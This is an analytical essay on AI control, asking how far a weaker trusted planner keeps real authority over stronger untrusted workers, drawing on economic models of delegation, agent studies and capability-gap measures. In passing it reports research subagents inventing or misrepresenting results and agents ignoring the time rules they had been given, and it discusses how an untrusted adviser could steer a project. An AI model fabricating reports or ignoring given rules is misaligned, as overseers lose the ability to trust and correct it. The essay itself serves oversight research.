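In a pilot study, Su and colleagues gave an untrained 8-billion-parameter model 300 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They told it to get the best results at the lowest cost, and let it call GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and two models with 32 billion parameters. It passed the work to GPT-5 in 73% of cases.

Su and colleagues treat this as a bias that training should remove. If cost doesn't matter, though, deferring is sensible for a model that can answer very few of these questions by itself. Their main experiment, which gave six untrained planners a larger set of workers and tools, also suggests that deferring helped. The table compares how often each planner called GPT-5, averaged over three benchmarks, with its score on Humanity's Last Exam.

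| Untrained planner | Calls to GPT-5 per task | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.2 | 34.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 6.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.0 | 30.6 |
| Llama-Nemotron-49B | 5.1 | 25.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.7 | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.8 | 19.7 |

Among the six untrained planners, those that called GPT-5 most scored highest. Llama-3.3-70B has almost nine times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but it mostly called another copy of itself and came last. We can't conclude that calling GPT-5 caused the higher scores, because there were only six planners and they differed in other ways too. Even so, a developer who picked an untrained planner by its score would tend to pick one that hands most of the work to GPT-5. The trained 8-billion-parameter planner, however, scored higher than all six with fewer calls to GPT-5.

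### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied the same problem in companies, where managers often know less than the people they manage. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority (the right to decide) from real authority (effective control over decisions). For example, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever projects their divisions propose.

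In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects that look identical until someone investigates. The principal learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. An informed principal picks the project she likes best, worth B to her. An uninformed principal accepts the agent's proposal, because choosing blindly could be much worse. The agent proposes his own favourite, which is worth a fraction α of B to her on average. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected gain is:

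gain = E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B

As an invented example, suppose a weak planner can work out the best next step 10% of the time and its adviser 80% of the time, α is 0.9, and the best step is worth 100. The planner's gain is 10 + 64.8 = 74.8. The planner makes 10% of the decisions and the adviser makes 72%. In the other 18%, neither can work out the best step. The planner could overrule the adviser at any time, but doing so without better information would only lower the gain.

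If the adviser had the formal right to decide instead, the planner's gain would be 74, so the right is worth only 0.8 points to the planner. When α is 0.5, it is worth 4 points (46 with the right, 42 without). The right to decide is worth more when interests diverge, but the planner can use that right only when it finds something out for itself. Automated checks help because they give the planner information that doesn't come from the adviser.

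Aghion and Tirole also describe conditions that move real authority to subordinates, including overload and urgency. Outside examiners who first see a thesis when it is submitted usually have to accept it, because they have no time left to investigate. A planner would be in the same position if its workers sent reports faster than it could check them.

Their principal can reasonably accept proposals blindly because the agent's favourite project is good for her on average. With an untrusted adviser, nobody knows α. Their argument for delegation may not carry over either. They argue that an agent who can't be overruled has more reason to investigate, but it is unclear whether the risk of being overruled would affect an AI model's effort.

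### What a biased adviser costs

We can compare hearing advice with handing over the decision using a standard model from Crawford and Sobel. *The Economics of Advice* (2011) reviews it as the case where the decider can't commit in advance to how it will use the advice. The right action is a number θ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the adviser knows θ. The decider wants an action of θ, while the adviser wants θ + b, where b is the adviser's bias. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the action and what it wanted. For example, the action might be the share of a budget to spend on further experiments, with an adviser that always wants to spend ten percentage points too much (b = 0.1).

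A decider that ignores the advice does best by choosing 0.5, for an expected loss of 1/12, or 0.083. If it hands the decision to the adviser, the action is always 0.1 too high and the loss is 0.1², or 0.010.

If the decider hears the advice and then chooses, the result falls between these two. Exact advice doesn't work, because the adviser would overstate its numbers if the decider believed them. A decider that understood this would subtract the exaggeration, and the adviser would then exaggerate more. Vague advice can still be credible. With a bias of 0.1, the adviser can usefully report only whether θ is below or above 0.3. The decider responds with the middle of the reported range, 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". At θ = 0.3, the adviser's preferred action is 0.4, halfway between those two, so either message suits it equally. It prefers the low action when θ is below 0.3 and the high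 action when θ is above 0.3, so it reports honestly.

The average squared error in a range of width w is w²/12, so the expected loss is:

0.3 × 0.3²/12 + 0.7 × 0.7²/12 = 0.031

A smaller bias allows more precise advice, and a larger one makes advice useless.

| Adviser's bias | Ignore the advice | Hear it and decide | Hand over the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
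| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

Handing over the decision is better until the adviser's bias, b, exceeds about 0.29, the point where b² = 1/12. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the adviser's advice carries no credible information, so a decider that keeps control is guessing.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, made this comparison and found that a decider should hand over control unless the conflict of interest is large relative to its own uncertainty. He also found that keeping a veto usually makes the decider worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for a weak planner, because the right to refuse is one of the few powers it keeps when it adopts another model's plan.

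A planner can also hand over the decision without intending to. In a model by Deimen and Szalay, the informed side honestly reports its conclusions but not the observations behind them, and the other side accepts the conclusions as reported. The outcome is the same as if the informed side had decided. A planner that reads only its workers' summaries and believes them is in much the same position.

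A compromise is to let the adviser decide within limits. *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004) calls this threshold delegation and finds that it is the best arrangement when the bias is small. In the budget example, where the bias is 0.1, the best limit is to let the adviser choose any action up to 0.9, which lowers the loss from 0.010 to about 0.009.

### When the bias is unknown and decisions add up

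The case for handing the decision to the adviser depends on knowing its bias, and nobody knows the bias of an untrusted model. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the adviser has no bias and a 10% chance that its bias is 1. The average bias is still 0.1, but the expected loss from handing over is 10% of 1², or 0.100. That is ten times the loss from a known bias of 0.1, and worse than ignoring the adviser.

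Limits help much more in this case. Actions above 1 are never right, and if the decider refuses them, the biased adviser always chooses 1 and the expected loss falls to 0.033. The unbiased adviser causes no loss. A developer who can't tell which kind of adviser the planner has would get more protection from fixed limits on spending, access and irreversible steps than the standard model suggests.

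The model also covers only one decision, while a planner may ask for advice dozens of times. Suppose a project involves 40 separate decisions, each with a bias of 0.1, and that their errors add up. If the planner hands over every decision, each action is 0.1 too high and the total error is 4. If it hears the advice and decides for itself, the individual errors are larger. But some are too high and others too low, so they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 1.1. Keeping control gives a smaller total error when there are four or more such decisions.

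This reversal matters only where errors accumulate across related choices, as they might if an adviser kept favouring one line of research. It also assumes that the adviser treats each decision separately. Alonso and Matouschek's model is closer to the planner's situation, since one long-lived principal faces a series of short-lived agents, but it too assumes that the agents' bias is constant. A real model's bias might depend on the subject or change with further training, and the planner would have to keep learning about it from results it can barely judge.

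### Whether the plan binds the workers

A plan affects the project only if the workers follow it, no matter who writes it. Oota and colleagues had models write plans, then gave each model its own plan while it worked through the task one action at a time. A program checked whether the planned steps appeared in the right order, allowing other actions in between. Oota and colleagues report that 22% to 45% of runs followed the plan on household tasks, software repairs and one set of web tasks, although their detailed results give 12% for Gemma-4-26B on software repairs. On another set of web tasks, 42% to 68% of runs followed the plan.

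Models followed longer plans less often. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, 5% to 21% of those with six or seven, and almost none of the longer ones. These figures are rough, because the program that checked whether models followed the plan agreed only modestly with two human annotators on a sample of 100 runs. The annotators agreed with each other only about as much, so it isn't always clear what counts as following a plan.

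Giving DeepSeek-V4-Flash a plan it was free to ignore did little good. Its success rate rose from 44% to 48% on household tasks and fell from 38% to 36% on software repairs. Using software to make it carry out a fixed plan helped on some tasks and hurt on others. Its success rate was then 56% on household tasks and 37% on software repairs, but on WebArena, the web tasks where models followed plans most often, it fell from 47% to 37%.

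Oota and colleagues emphasise a larger gain on the household tasks, from 48% to 92%. Most of that gain can't be credited to following the plan, because the better method tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result. A different planning method reached 96% when it was allowed three retries.

The same model planned and acted in all these runs, so they don't show what happens when the worker knows better than the planner. A strong worker might depart from a weak plan more often, because it notices the plan's mistakes, or less often, because it follows instructions more reliably. Its departures would probably help more often than a weak worker's. Liu's software workers also did better when they could use their own judgement first.

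In a planner-worker system, however, workers have little control over the order of the plan. The planner sends out one brief at a time, so a worker that has received only the second step can't skip to the fifth. It can depart from the plan only inside its own subtask, or influence later steps through its report. Smaller subtasks therefore leave workers less room to depart from the plan, though they also give the planner more reports to judge. But the same mechanism would make a plan from the strong model more binding, because once the planner adopted it, every worker would receive briefs based on it without knowing the plan's source.

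### Whether advice gives the strong model the project back

There is a good case that an adviser that says what to do next at every turn is effectively running the project, even if each consultation starts afresh. The adviser may not need memory, because it can read the current state in whatever the planner sends. Copies of the same model are also likely to favour similar choices, so separate consultations could push the project in one direction without any of them having a long-term plan. Pressure to perform well makes such deference more likely, since the untrained planners that deferred most scored highest and the trained Conductor learned to use strong workers as planners.

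The opposing argument is that an adviser has far less power than a model that runs the project. The planner decides when to ask, what to show and whether to act on the answer. *An explanation for every token* makes this argument about hints, which the driver can use only if it understands them. The adviser also has no tools in an arrangement like Anthropic's, and it can't follow up on advice the planner ignored. The planner can ask models from different developers the same question, and people can read what it asked and what it did with the answers.

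These safeguards help, but most of them depend on the planner having some basis for disagreeing with the adviser. Without one, the adviser in effect decides every question it is asked, and the planner's only remaining control is through fixed limits and its choice of questions. The planner gives up fairly little control when it asks how to carry out a step it has already chosen, but much more when it asks which line of work to pursue or whether the project has succeeded. A weak planner most needs help with those last two questions.

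A developer could measure how much authority the planner still has. The planner could record its choice before seeing the advice, which would show how often the advice changes that choice and, where results can be checked, whether the change was an improvement. The developer could also rerun the project with an equally capable adviser from another company. If the project then took a very different course, and a rerun with the original adviser changed it much less, the adviser was making the important decisions.

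## Research projects whose plan changes as results arrive

A software repair has a fixed goal, and a program can usually check whether the repair works. In research, the plan is a set of guesses about what matters, and any result may show that some of them were wrong. The planner then has to revise the plan based on work it couldn't have done itself.

The planner chooses the research question and each next experiment. When a result is surprising, it decides whether the result changes only the answer or the question as well. It also decides when to stop, either because the question is settled or because the approach isn't working. Workers can advise on these decisions, but like the helpers in factored cognition, they don't know the whole project, so only the planner can compare a new result with everything that came before it.

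Research steps also tend to depend on one another, and groups of models did worst on tasks like that in Kim and colleagues' comparison. Some loss of performance is therefore likely even with a strong planner.

### A contaminated test set

Suppose a team wants to know why a fine-tuning method (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) lowers accuracy on long inputs. On a test of 500 questions, each about a long document, the original model answers 71% correctly and the fine-tuned model 59%. (All numbers here are invented.) The planner guesses that the model lost some of its ability to use long documents because the fine-tuning examples were too short. It plans to find the document length at which accuracy starts to fall, then repeat the fine-tuning with longer examples.

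The first brief asks a worker to report both models' accuracy for each range of document length. While setting up the test, the worker accidentally cuts off most of each document, and the original model still gets many answers right. The worker then removes the documents, and the original model still answers 180 of the 200 questions from an old public collection but almost none of the 300 that the team wrote. The likely explanation is contamination, meaning that the old questions were in the original model's training data and it memorized the answers.

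With the documents restored, the scores look like this:

| Questions | Original model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 from the old collection | 190 correct (95%) | 130 correct (65%) |
| 300 written by the team | 165 correct (55%) | 165 correct (55%) |
| All 500 | 355 correct (71%) | 295 correct (59%) |

The whole 12-point drop comes from questions that the original model could answer from memory. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model forget some answers, and the effect on its use of long documents that the team was trying to explain may not exist.

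The brief didn't include looking for this, so a worker that corrected its mistake and returned the requested figures would have followed its instructions perfectly. To be useful, the worker has to notice that it's odd for a model to be able to answer questions about a missing document, check that this wasn't a fluke, and report it. The report should say which questions were affected and how many the model got right without the documents, so that the planner can have another worker check. A vaguer statement, such as "Some test items may be contaminated", would be accurate but easy to ignore. Unlike in the astropy case, where the worker could add the missing parameter within its own subtask, this finding requires a change to the plan, which the worker can't see.

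The planner has to work out for itself that a score on remembered questions doesn't measure the use of long documents, so the drop may be an artefact. It also has to remember which earlier results used the same test. It should then stop the experiments on length and find out whether any drop remains on clean questions. With only 300 clean questions, it could still miss a real drop of several points, so the next brief might ask for more.

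If the worker doesn't report the problem, the planner carries on and orders fine-tuning with longer examples. Suppose some of those examples happen to come from the same public collection. The score recovers to 69%, and the team concludes that longer examples protect the model's ability to use long documents. Every worker did its subtask correctly, and an automatic check would have confirmed every score.

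If the worker reports the problem but the planner doesn't understand it, the planner may add a sentence about possible contamination to the paper's limitations and continue as before. It could also abandon the project over a false alarm, though in this case a second worker could determine whether the contamination is real by rerunning the models without the documents.

A developer can make both failures less likely by requiring every report to list anything unexpected and every test to include a run without the documents. But somebody has to think of such checks in advance, and a project can go wrong in ways nobody anticipated.

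### Agents that could run experiments but not a project

Real research agents have made mistakes much like the planner's in this example. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was about how language models' personas are structured and can be controlled. The other was how to detect when a model that works with tables receives data unlike any it has processed before. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and GPU time.

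The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the agent software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' initial hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early ideas, but problems began when results came in. The agent on the persona project planned to spend 36 to 48 hours testing three methods, but it got basic positive results from one and dropped the others after five hours. The agent on the detector project considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests and artificial data. With 110 hours left, it decided to write a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

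AI reviewers had pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, as the planner in the example does when it mentions contamination and continues.

The agents were much better at catching individual errors. When repeating one experiment on a second model seemed to reverse the main finding, the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues also found five cases in which subagents had invented or misrepresented results. The orchestrator, which had been told to double-check their work, caught all five. But the orchestrator and its subagents apparently ran on the same model, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that a weaker planner would miss more of a stronger worker's errors.

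The agents were also poor at deciding when to stop. Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent, and one agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the agent instead used up its model budget in just over two days, leaving little for testing its final idea properly.

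Instructions did not solve this, because the agents acknowledged rules about how long to explore and later ignored them. A developer would do better to enforce such limits in software, for instance by reserving part of the budget for a fresh start after repeated rejections. The planner-worker arrangement could help, since a short-horizon worker with no record of the failed approach has no reason to stick to it. The agents in the study could start subagents without that history, but rarely used them to start again.

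The study covered only two projects, and newer models may do better. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't just report failure, which may have encouraged the weak negative results. Some team members acknowledge that they were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. But the agents' own reviewers agreed with the human reviewers that the papers weren't good enough, so human bias is unlikely to explain the whole result.

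### What OpenAI and Anthropic report about their own research

The companies that build these models also say that people provide most of the direction, though nobody outside has checked their figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

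OpenAI also reports that high-level planning makes up a minimal share of the text its agents write. That share is limited evidence of planning's importance, because a few words of planning can matter a great deal, as they did in Liu's software repairs. The rate of human intervention is better evidence, although some interventions may have supplied missing information rather than better judgement.

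Anthropic's figures from June 2026, also self-reported, suggest that models are improving quickly at choosing the next step. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared people's choices in research sessions with those of its best model. Opus 4.5's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time in April 2026. The company still considered people better at deciding which problems matter and recognising dead ends. Its agents also wrote code faster than people could review it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

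These reports fit the findings of Kirgis and colleagues, who saw that execution is no longer the main obstacle on well-defined tasks of up to a few days. Models can often choose a sensible next step, but they have more trouble judging whether the whole project is heading in the right direction. If the strongest models keep getting better at choosing steps while the trusted planner stays the same, leaving those choices to the planner will reduce performance more and more.

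### Predicting which ideas will work

Ideas that sound promising often fail when tried. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and implemented 288 changes to working solutions for eight tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark built from past data-science competitions. Among the changes meant to improve the score, 88% of Claude Fable 5.1's succeeded, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's.

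For half of the ideas, the models had to propose plausible changes that would make the score worse, but some of those changes improved it. GPT-6 Astra suggested making one part of a dog-breed classifier much simpler by penalising large weights ten times as heavily. The score rose by one standard deviation of the results on that task. Claude Opus 5.5, the best predictor in the study, had expected it to fall by 1.29 standard deviations.

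Five models saw the task, the existing code and each proposed change, then predicted the change's effect. R² is the share of the variation in a model's predictions that the real outcomes explain. If predictions and outcomes follow bell curves, the change a model ranks highest achieves, on average, √R² times the gain of the best change, with both gains measured from the average change.

| Model | R² | Gain from its top-ranked idea, relative to the best idea | Predicted the right direction |
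|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% |

A planner with Kimi K3's judgement would therefore gain about half as much from each choice as one with Opus 5.5's, but it could make up the difference by running more experiments. Under the same bell-curve assumption, and with 15 ideas to choose from, Kimi K3 could match Opus 5.5's single choice by trying its top three and keeping the best. Choosing at random would take about six attempts. Running these extra experiments is practical when each takes ten minutes, but not when each means training a large model.

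Running more experiments helps only if the score measures the right thing. In a competition to predict which requests for a free pizza succeed, Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column showing whether the giver's username was known. This raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations, presumably because the giver is known mainly when somebody gave a pizza, so the column reveals much of the answer. Opus 5.5 had predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi K3 had predicted a fall. A planner that kept whatever scored highest would keep the column. That would be a serious mistake if the project were about what makes a request persuasive, and the planner would have to notice it independently because the score would not reveal it.

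A stronger worker did little to improve the results of a poor idea. In a separate test, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented each other's ideas as well as their own, and 58 of 66 ideas gave nearly the same result whichever model implemented them. The exceptions included ideas that left choices to the worker, such as which extra data to use. A weak planner might therefore get more from a strong worker by leaving such choices open. However, each idea was a single change with at most 15 minutes to run, which left little room for the worker's skill to matter. Bansal and colleagues also ran each idea in the main dataset only once.

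### Training small models to choose between ideas

Models can learn to predict results from past research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of ideas from published papers and had models predict which idea in each pair had performed better. Training on 6,000 pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from about 52% to 77%. On a harder set of 45 pairs about language processing, their system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, but it suggests that people also find these predictions difficult. On unpublished ideas from another research project, the system scored 63.6% in a much smaller test.

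In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on roughly 10,000 pairs of research ideas from language-processing leaderboards. On ideas from that field, it picked the better one 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without such training. Outside language processing, the best trained versions scored 48% to 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. An answer counted only if the model chose the same idea whichever was shown first, so guessing would score between 25% and 50%, depending on how consistently the model guessed. The best scores outside language processing may therefore reflect little skill.

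This is useful for a planner in a well-documented field, and less so for a project that moves into a new area. In the earlier example, the planner has no leaderboard of similar ideas to consult when the contamination appears. Some of the trained models also gave poor reasons for their choices. One version tended to cite recency as the reason an idea was better, even though the descriptions contained no dates. Human supervisors therefore shouldn't rely on a planner's explanation as evidence that its choice was sound.

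The planner's age may matter as well as its size. The training that worked well for GPT-4.1 raised GPT-3.5-turbo only from 45.0% to 53.7%. Wen and colleagues suspect this was partly because GPT-3.5-turbo's knowledge ended in 2021. A developer who chooses an old model because it is weak enough to trust may get one that doesn't know the field, so a small recent model could be a better choice.

GPT-4.1's predictions also depended on what it read about earlier work. It scored 42.0% on 600 of the pairs without any papers, 38.8% with the abstracts of related papers, and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers written for the question at hand. Workers' reports are summaries too, so a planner may choose better experiments if each brief tells the worker what decision the report is for, though this also reveals more of the project to the worker.

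### What better choices are worth over a whole run

A planner that can't predict results may be able to order a quick trial. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this with a research agent that had 24 hours to work on each of 20 machine-learning tasks. At each step, the agent wrote 15 possible changes to its current solution and ran one in full. A score of 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out, and 0 matches the worst result among the agents tested.

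| How the agent picked the next experiment | Average score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| A model compared the plans and code | 0.711 |
| A model also ran short trials | 0.729 |
| The agent ran every candidate and kept the best, with the extra time not counted | 0.748 |

Perfect choices at this step would have raised the score by only 0.064, or about 9% of the random agent's score. Comparing plans and code achieved about 40% of that gain, and short trials achieved about 70%, though both results were only just statistically significant. The same model, Qwen3.6-27B, proposed the changes and chose between them, so the study doesn't test a capability gap between planner and worker. But it suggests that a planner that chooses between experiments no better than chance might lose little when a stronger model proposes sensible ones and a trustworthy score shows which worked.

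In a separate test on pairs of past solutions, three leading models picked the better one 65% to 67% of the time from reading them. GPT-5 picked correctly 78.5% of the time after five minutes of trials and 84.0% after four hours. A short-horizon worker can run a short trial as a bounded subtask, which gives the planner measured evidence instead of another model's opinion. But the trials had to resemble the full experiment. Foster and colleagues found that trials were less reliable when they used only part of the data or left out the learning rate schedule.

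### Research benchmarks with separate planners and workers

There seems to be no published test of a weaker planner over stronger workers on MLE-bench, RE-Bench (seven research-engineering problems) or PaperBench (replicating published AI papers). The nearest is *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), but its planner was the stronger model. Gemini 3.1 Pro planned and supervised, while the lighter Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote and reviewed the code. The system earned a medal in 70.7% of MLE-bench's 75 competitions in 24 hours, equal to the best earlier result, and in 76.0% in 48 hours.

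The planner keeps a written record of the problems that might be limiting performance, possible solutions to each, the evidence, and a confidence between 0 and 1 for each solution. It chooses the next experiment by a simple rule:

priority = confidence in the solution / (previous attempts on the same problem + 1)

A solution with a confidence of 0.8 gets a priority of 0.2 if the system has already tried to solve that problem three times. A solution with a confidence of 0.3 to a problem that nobody has tried gets a priority of 0.3, so the system tries it first. The rule pushes the planner away from an approach that keeps failing. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study needed that push, and a weak planner can follow the rule as easily as a strong one.

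The record also seems to help. On 22 of the tasks, the system's first complete solution earned a medal 57.6% of the time. The same models earned one 12.1% of the time when they only wrote and improved code, and 28.8% when they also searched for relevant methods first. A weak planner could keep the same kind of record, but to fill it in, it would have to diagnose what limits performance, and that part probably needs the stronger model.

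The rule would not have helped the project with the contaminated test. The system raises its confidence in a solution when an experiment improves the score by enough, so it would have raised its confidence in the wrong explanation when longer fine-tuning examples brought the score back to 69%. Chen and colleagues keep the correct answers on a separate grading service so that workers can't see them, but this doesn't help if a model learned the answers before the project began.

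Other benchmarks could test the arrangement with little change. *MLR-Bench* (2025) tries different models for research ideas and proposals and gives the experiments to a single coding agent, so a weak model could write the proposal for a stronger agent. Because the stages follow a fixed order, this would test the initial plan but not how the planner responds to results. Evidence on small models working alone is also limited. *Towards Persistent Case-Based Memory for Autonomous Data Science* (2026) found no published end-to-end MLE-bench test of recent small open models running a data-science agent.

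The size of the loss in research therefore has to be inferred. The evidence on choosing experiments suggests that the loss is modest when experiments take few resources, the goal is fixed and the score can be trusted, and that extra runs or short trials could recover much of it. This inference is fairly weak because it combines studies of single decisions and leaves out losses from writing briefs and misreading reports. It also assumes that somebody, probably a strong worker, proposes good candidates.

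The performance lost by using a weak planner for open-ended research can't yet be estimated even roughly, because the strong model also failed in Kirgis and colleagues' study. The loss might be small today, but it could grow quickly once strong models can manage such projects by themselves.

A smaller experiment could measure part of the problem now. Researchers could hide a contaminated test set in an otherwise ordinary project, keep the same strong workers, and vary only the planner. They would count how often a worker reports the anomaly and how often the planner then changes the plan. Including some false alarms would show whether the planner can tell them from real problems or changes the plan after every warning.

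## How large a capability gap can be tolerated

The tolerable capability gap between a weaker planner and its stronger workers depends on what the developer wants from the arrangement. Even when the work is good enough, the gap may be too wide for the planner to make real decisions.

### Three standards

At a minimum, the pair should do better than the trusted model alone, so that the recovered share is above zero. Otherwise the developer could use only the trusted model and avoid the expense and risk of strong workers. Żywot and colleagues' pair did not meet this minimum with reasoning switched off.

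The pair also has to perform close enough to the strong model alone that people will use it. A company whose competitors let their strongest models run whole projects may reject a system that performs like last year's models, while a team doing sensitive work might accept it. It helps to express the loss as a delay, measured as the time since the best single model was only as good as the pair is now.

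Finally, the gap has to be small enough for the planner to judge the workers' proposals for itself. The planner doesn't need to be able to do the work, but it needs some basis for rejecting a proposal, and the proposals it rejects should be worse on average than the ones it accepts. Otherwise the workers are in effect making the decisions, even if the project goes well.

Developers need to measure the pair's score and the planner's independence separately, because a system can do well on one and badly on the other. Su and colleagues' untrained planner scored well but decided very little, because it passed most of its work to GPT-5. A driver that acts only on hints it can explain decides more for itself but scores worse.

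### Ways to express the gap

Parameter counts are a poor guide to ability. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, with 35 billion parameters, scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, while the older Llama 3.1-405B, with 405 billion, scores 129. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The scale is arbitrary, as Globaia explains. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Scores can move by a few points when Epoch recalculates the index, and many are uncertain by two or three points either way.

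METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures them by time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete, usually with a 50% success rate. On METR's original tasks, the horizon doubled about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, a model one year behind the frontier would have about an eighth of the frontier's horizon. Because this gap is a ratio, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the horizon before comparing it with the index.

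The time horizon is a convenient measure here because developers can state the length of a subtask in the same unit. But in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's data on their own use of AI that real research tasks are messier than benchmark tasks, and that the real tasks models can complete are much shorter.

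Elo ratings, which come from chess, express a gap as the chance that one side beats the other:

chance that the stronger side wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, rates language models on a scale where a 100-point lead gives a model a 64% chance of being preferred over the lower-rated one, and a 400-point lead gives it a 91% chance. These ratings partly reflect what people like to read, which has little to do with whether a model can run a project.

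The index and the time horizon mostly reflect tasks that a program can mark, but a planner's job is largely judgement. METR's update included some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch's own work. None of them, including the two that lead the index, met Epoch's standard for an employee.

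This is mildly encouraging for the use of weak planners. If the strongest models have improved less at judgement than at coding, a gap on the index overstates what a developer gives up by leaving the judgement to a weaker model. But the index can also understate the gap on some kinds of problem. Gemini 3 Flash is only 3 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the index, yet it solved far fewer of Elasky and colleagues' visual logic puzzles.

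### The tested pairs on Epoch's scale

Epoch has scored both models in six of the weak-over-strong pairs that Dong et al. and Kim et al. tested. A range covers the scores of different versions of the same model.

| Study | Weak planner | Strong worker | Gap | Effect of using the weak planner instead of the strong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | GPT-5 nano (141) | GPT-5 mini (146) | 5 | 22 points worse |
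| Dong and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135–136) | Gemini 2.5 Flash (141–143) | 5–8 | 31 points worse |
| Dong and colleagues | DeepSeek-V3 (133–137) | DeepSeek-R1 (140–142) | 3–9 | 1 point worse |
| Kim and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 3.7 (142) | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (147) | 5 | 10 points better |
| Kim and colleagues | GPT-5 nano (141) | GPT-5 (150) | 9 | Worse |
| Kim and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash (135–136) | Gemini 2.5 Pro (143–146) | 7–11 | Worse |

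The largest of these gaps is about 11 points, or roughly nine months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A developer who put GPT-5 in charge of the strongest models of late 2026 would face a gap of about 17 points, well outside the range tested.

Within that range, the size of the gap predicts little. Of two pairs with a 5-point gap, one lost 22 points of performance and the other gained 10. The size of the gap also depends on the index used to measure it. The Anthropic and OpenAI gaps were nearly equal on Kim and colleagues' ability index, but on Epoch's the Anthropic gap was clearly smaller (5 points against 9). This smaller gap may help explain why only the Anthropic team did better with a weak orchestrator.

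Trained planners have worked with much larger gaps. Su and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, which Epoch has not scored. Two older open models of similar size, Llama 3.1-8B and Gemma 2 9B, score 115 and 120. Even if Qwen3-8B would score 125, GPT-5 was about 25 points above it, and the trained planner matched GPT-5 on all three benchmarks. Training and the kind of task therefore seem to matter more than the gap, at least when the tasks have answers a computer can check.

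### Oversight games and the Elo gap

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how a weaker model's success at overseeing a stronger one changes with the gap between them. The study represented oversight as games in which a "guard" has to catch or out-judge an opponent. Every model played both roles against the others, and its win rates gave it one Elo rating as guard and another as opponent. The study then compared these ratings with the models' Chatbot Arena ratings, which it used as a measure of general ability.

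They expected each curve to have three parts. Skill at the game stays flat while a model is too weak to play, rises linearly with general ability above some threshold, and levels off above a second threshold because the model already plays perfectly. A simple counting game, won by the first player to reach 21, roughly showed this pattern.

The main experiments used four games:

- In Mafia, a party game, five villagers try to work out through discussion which player is secretly against them.
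- In debate, the guard is the judge, who can't see the source text, and the opponents are the two debaters.
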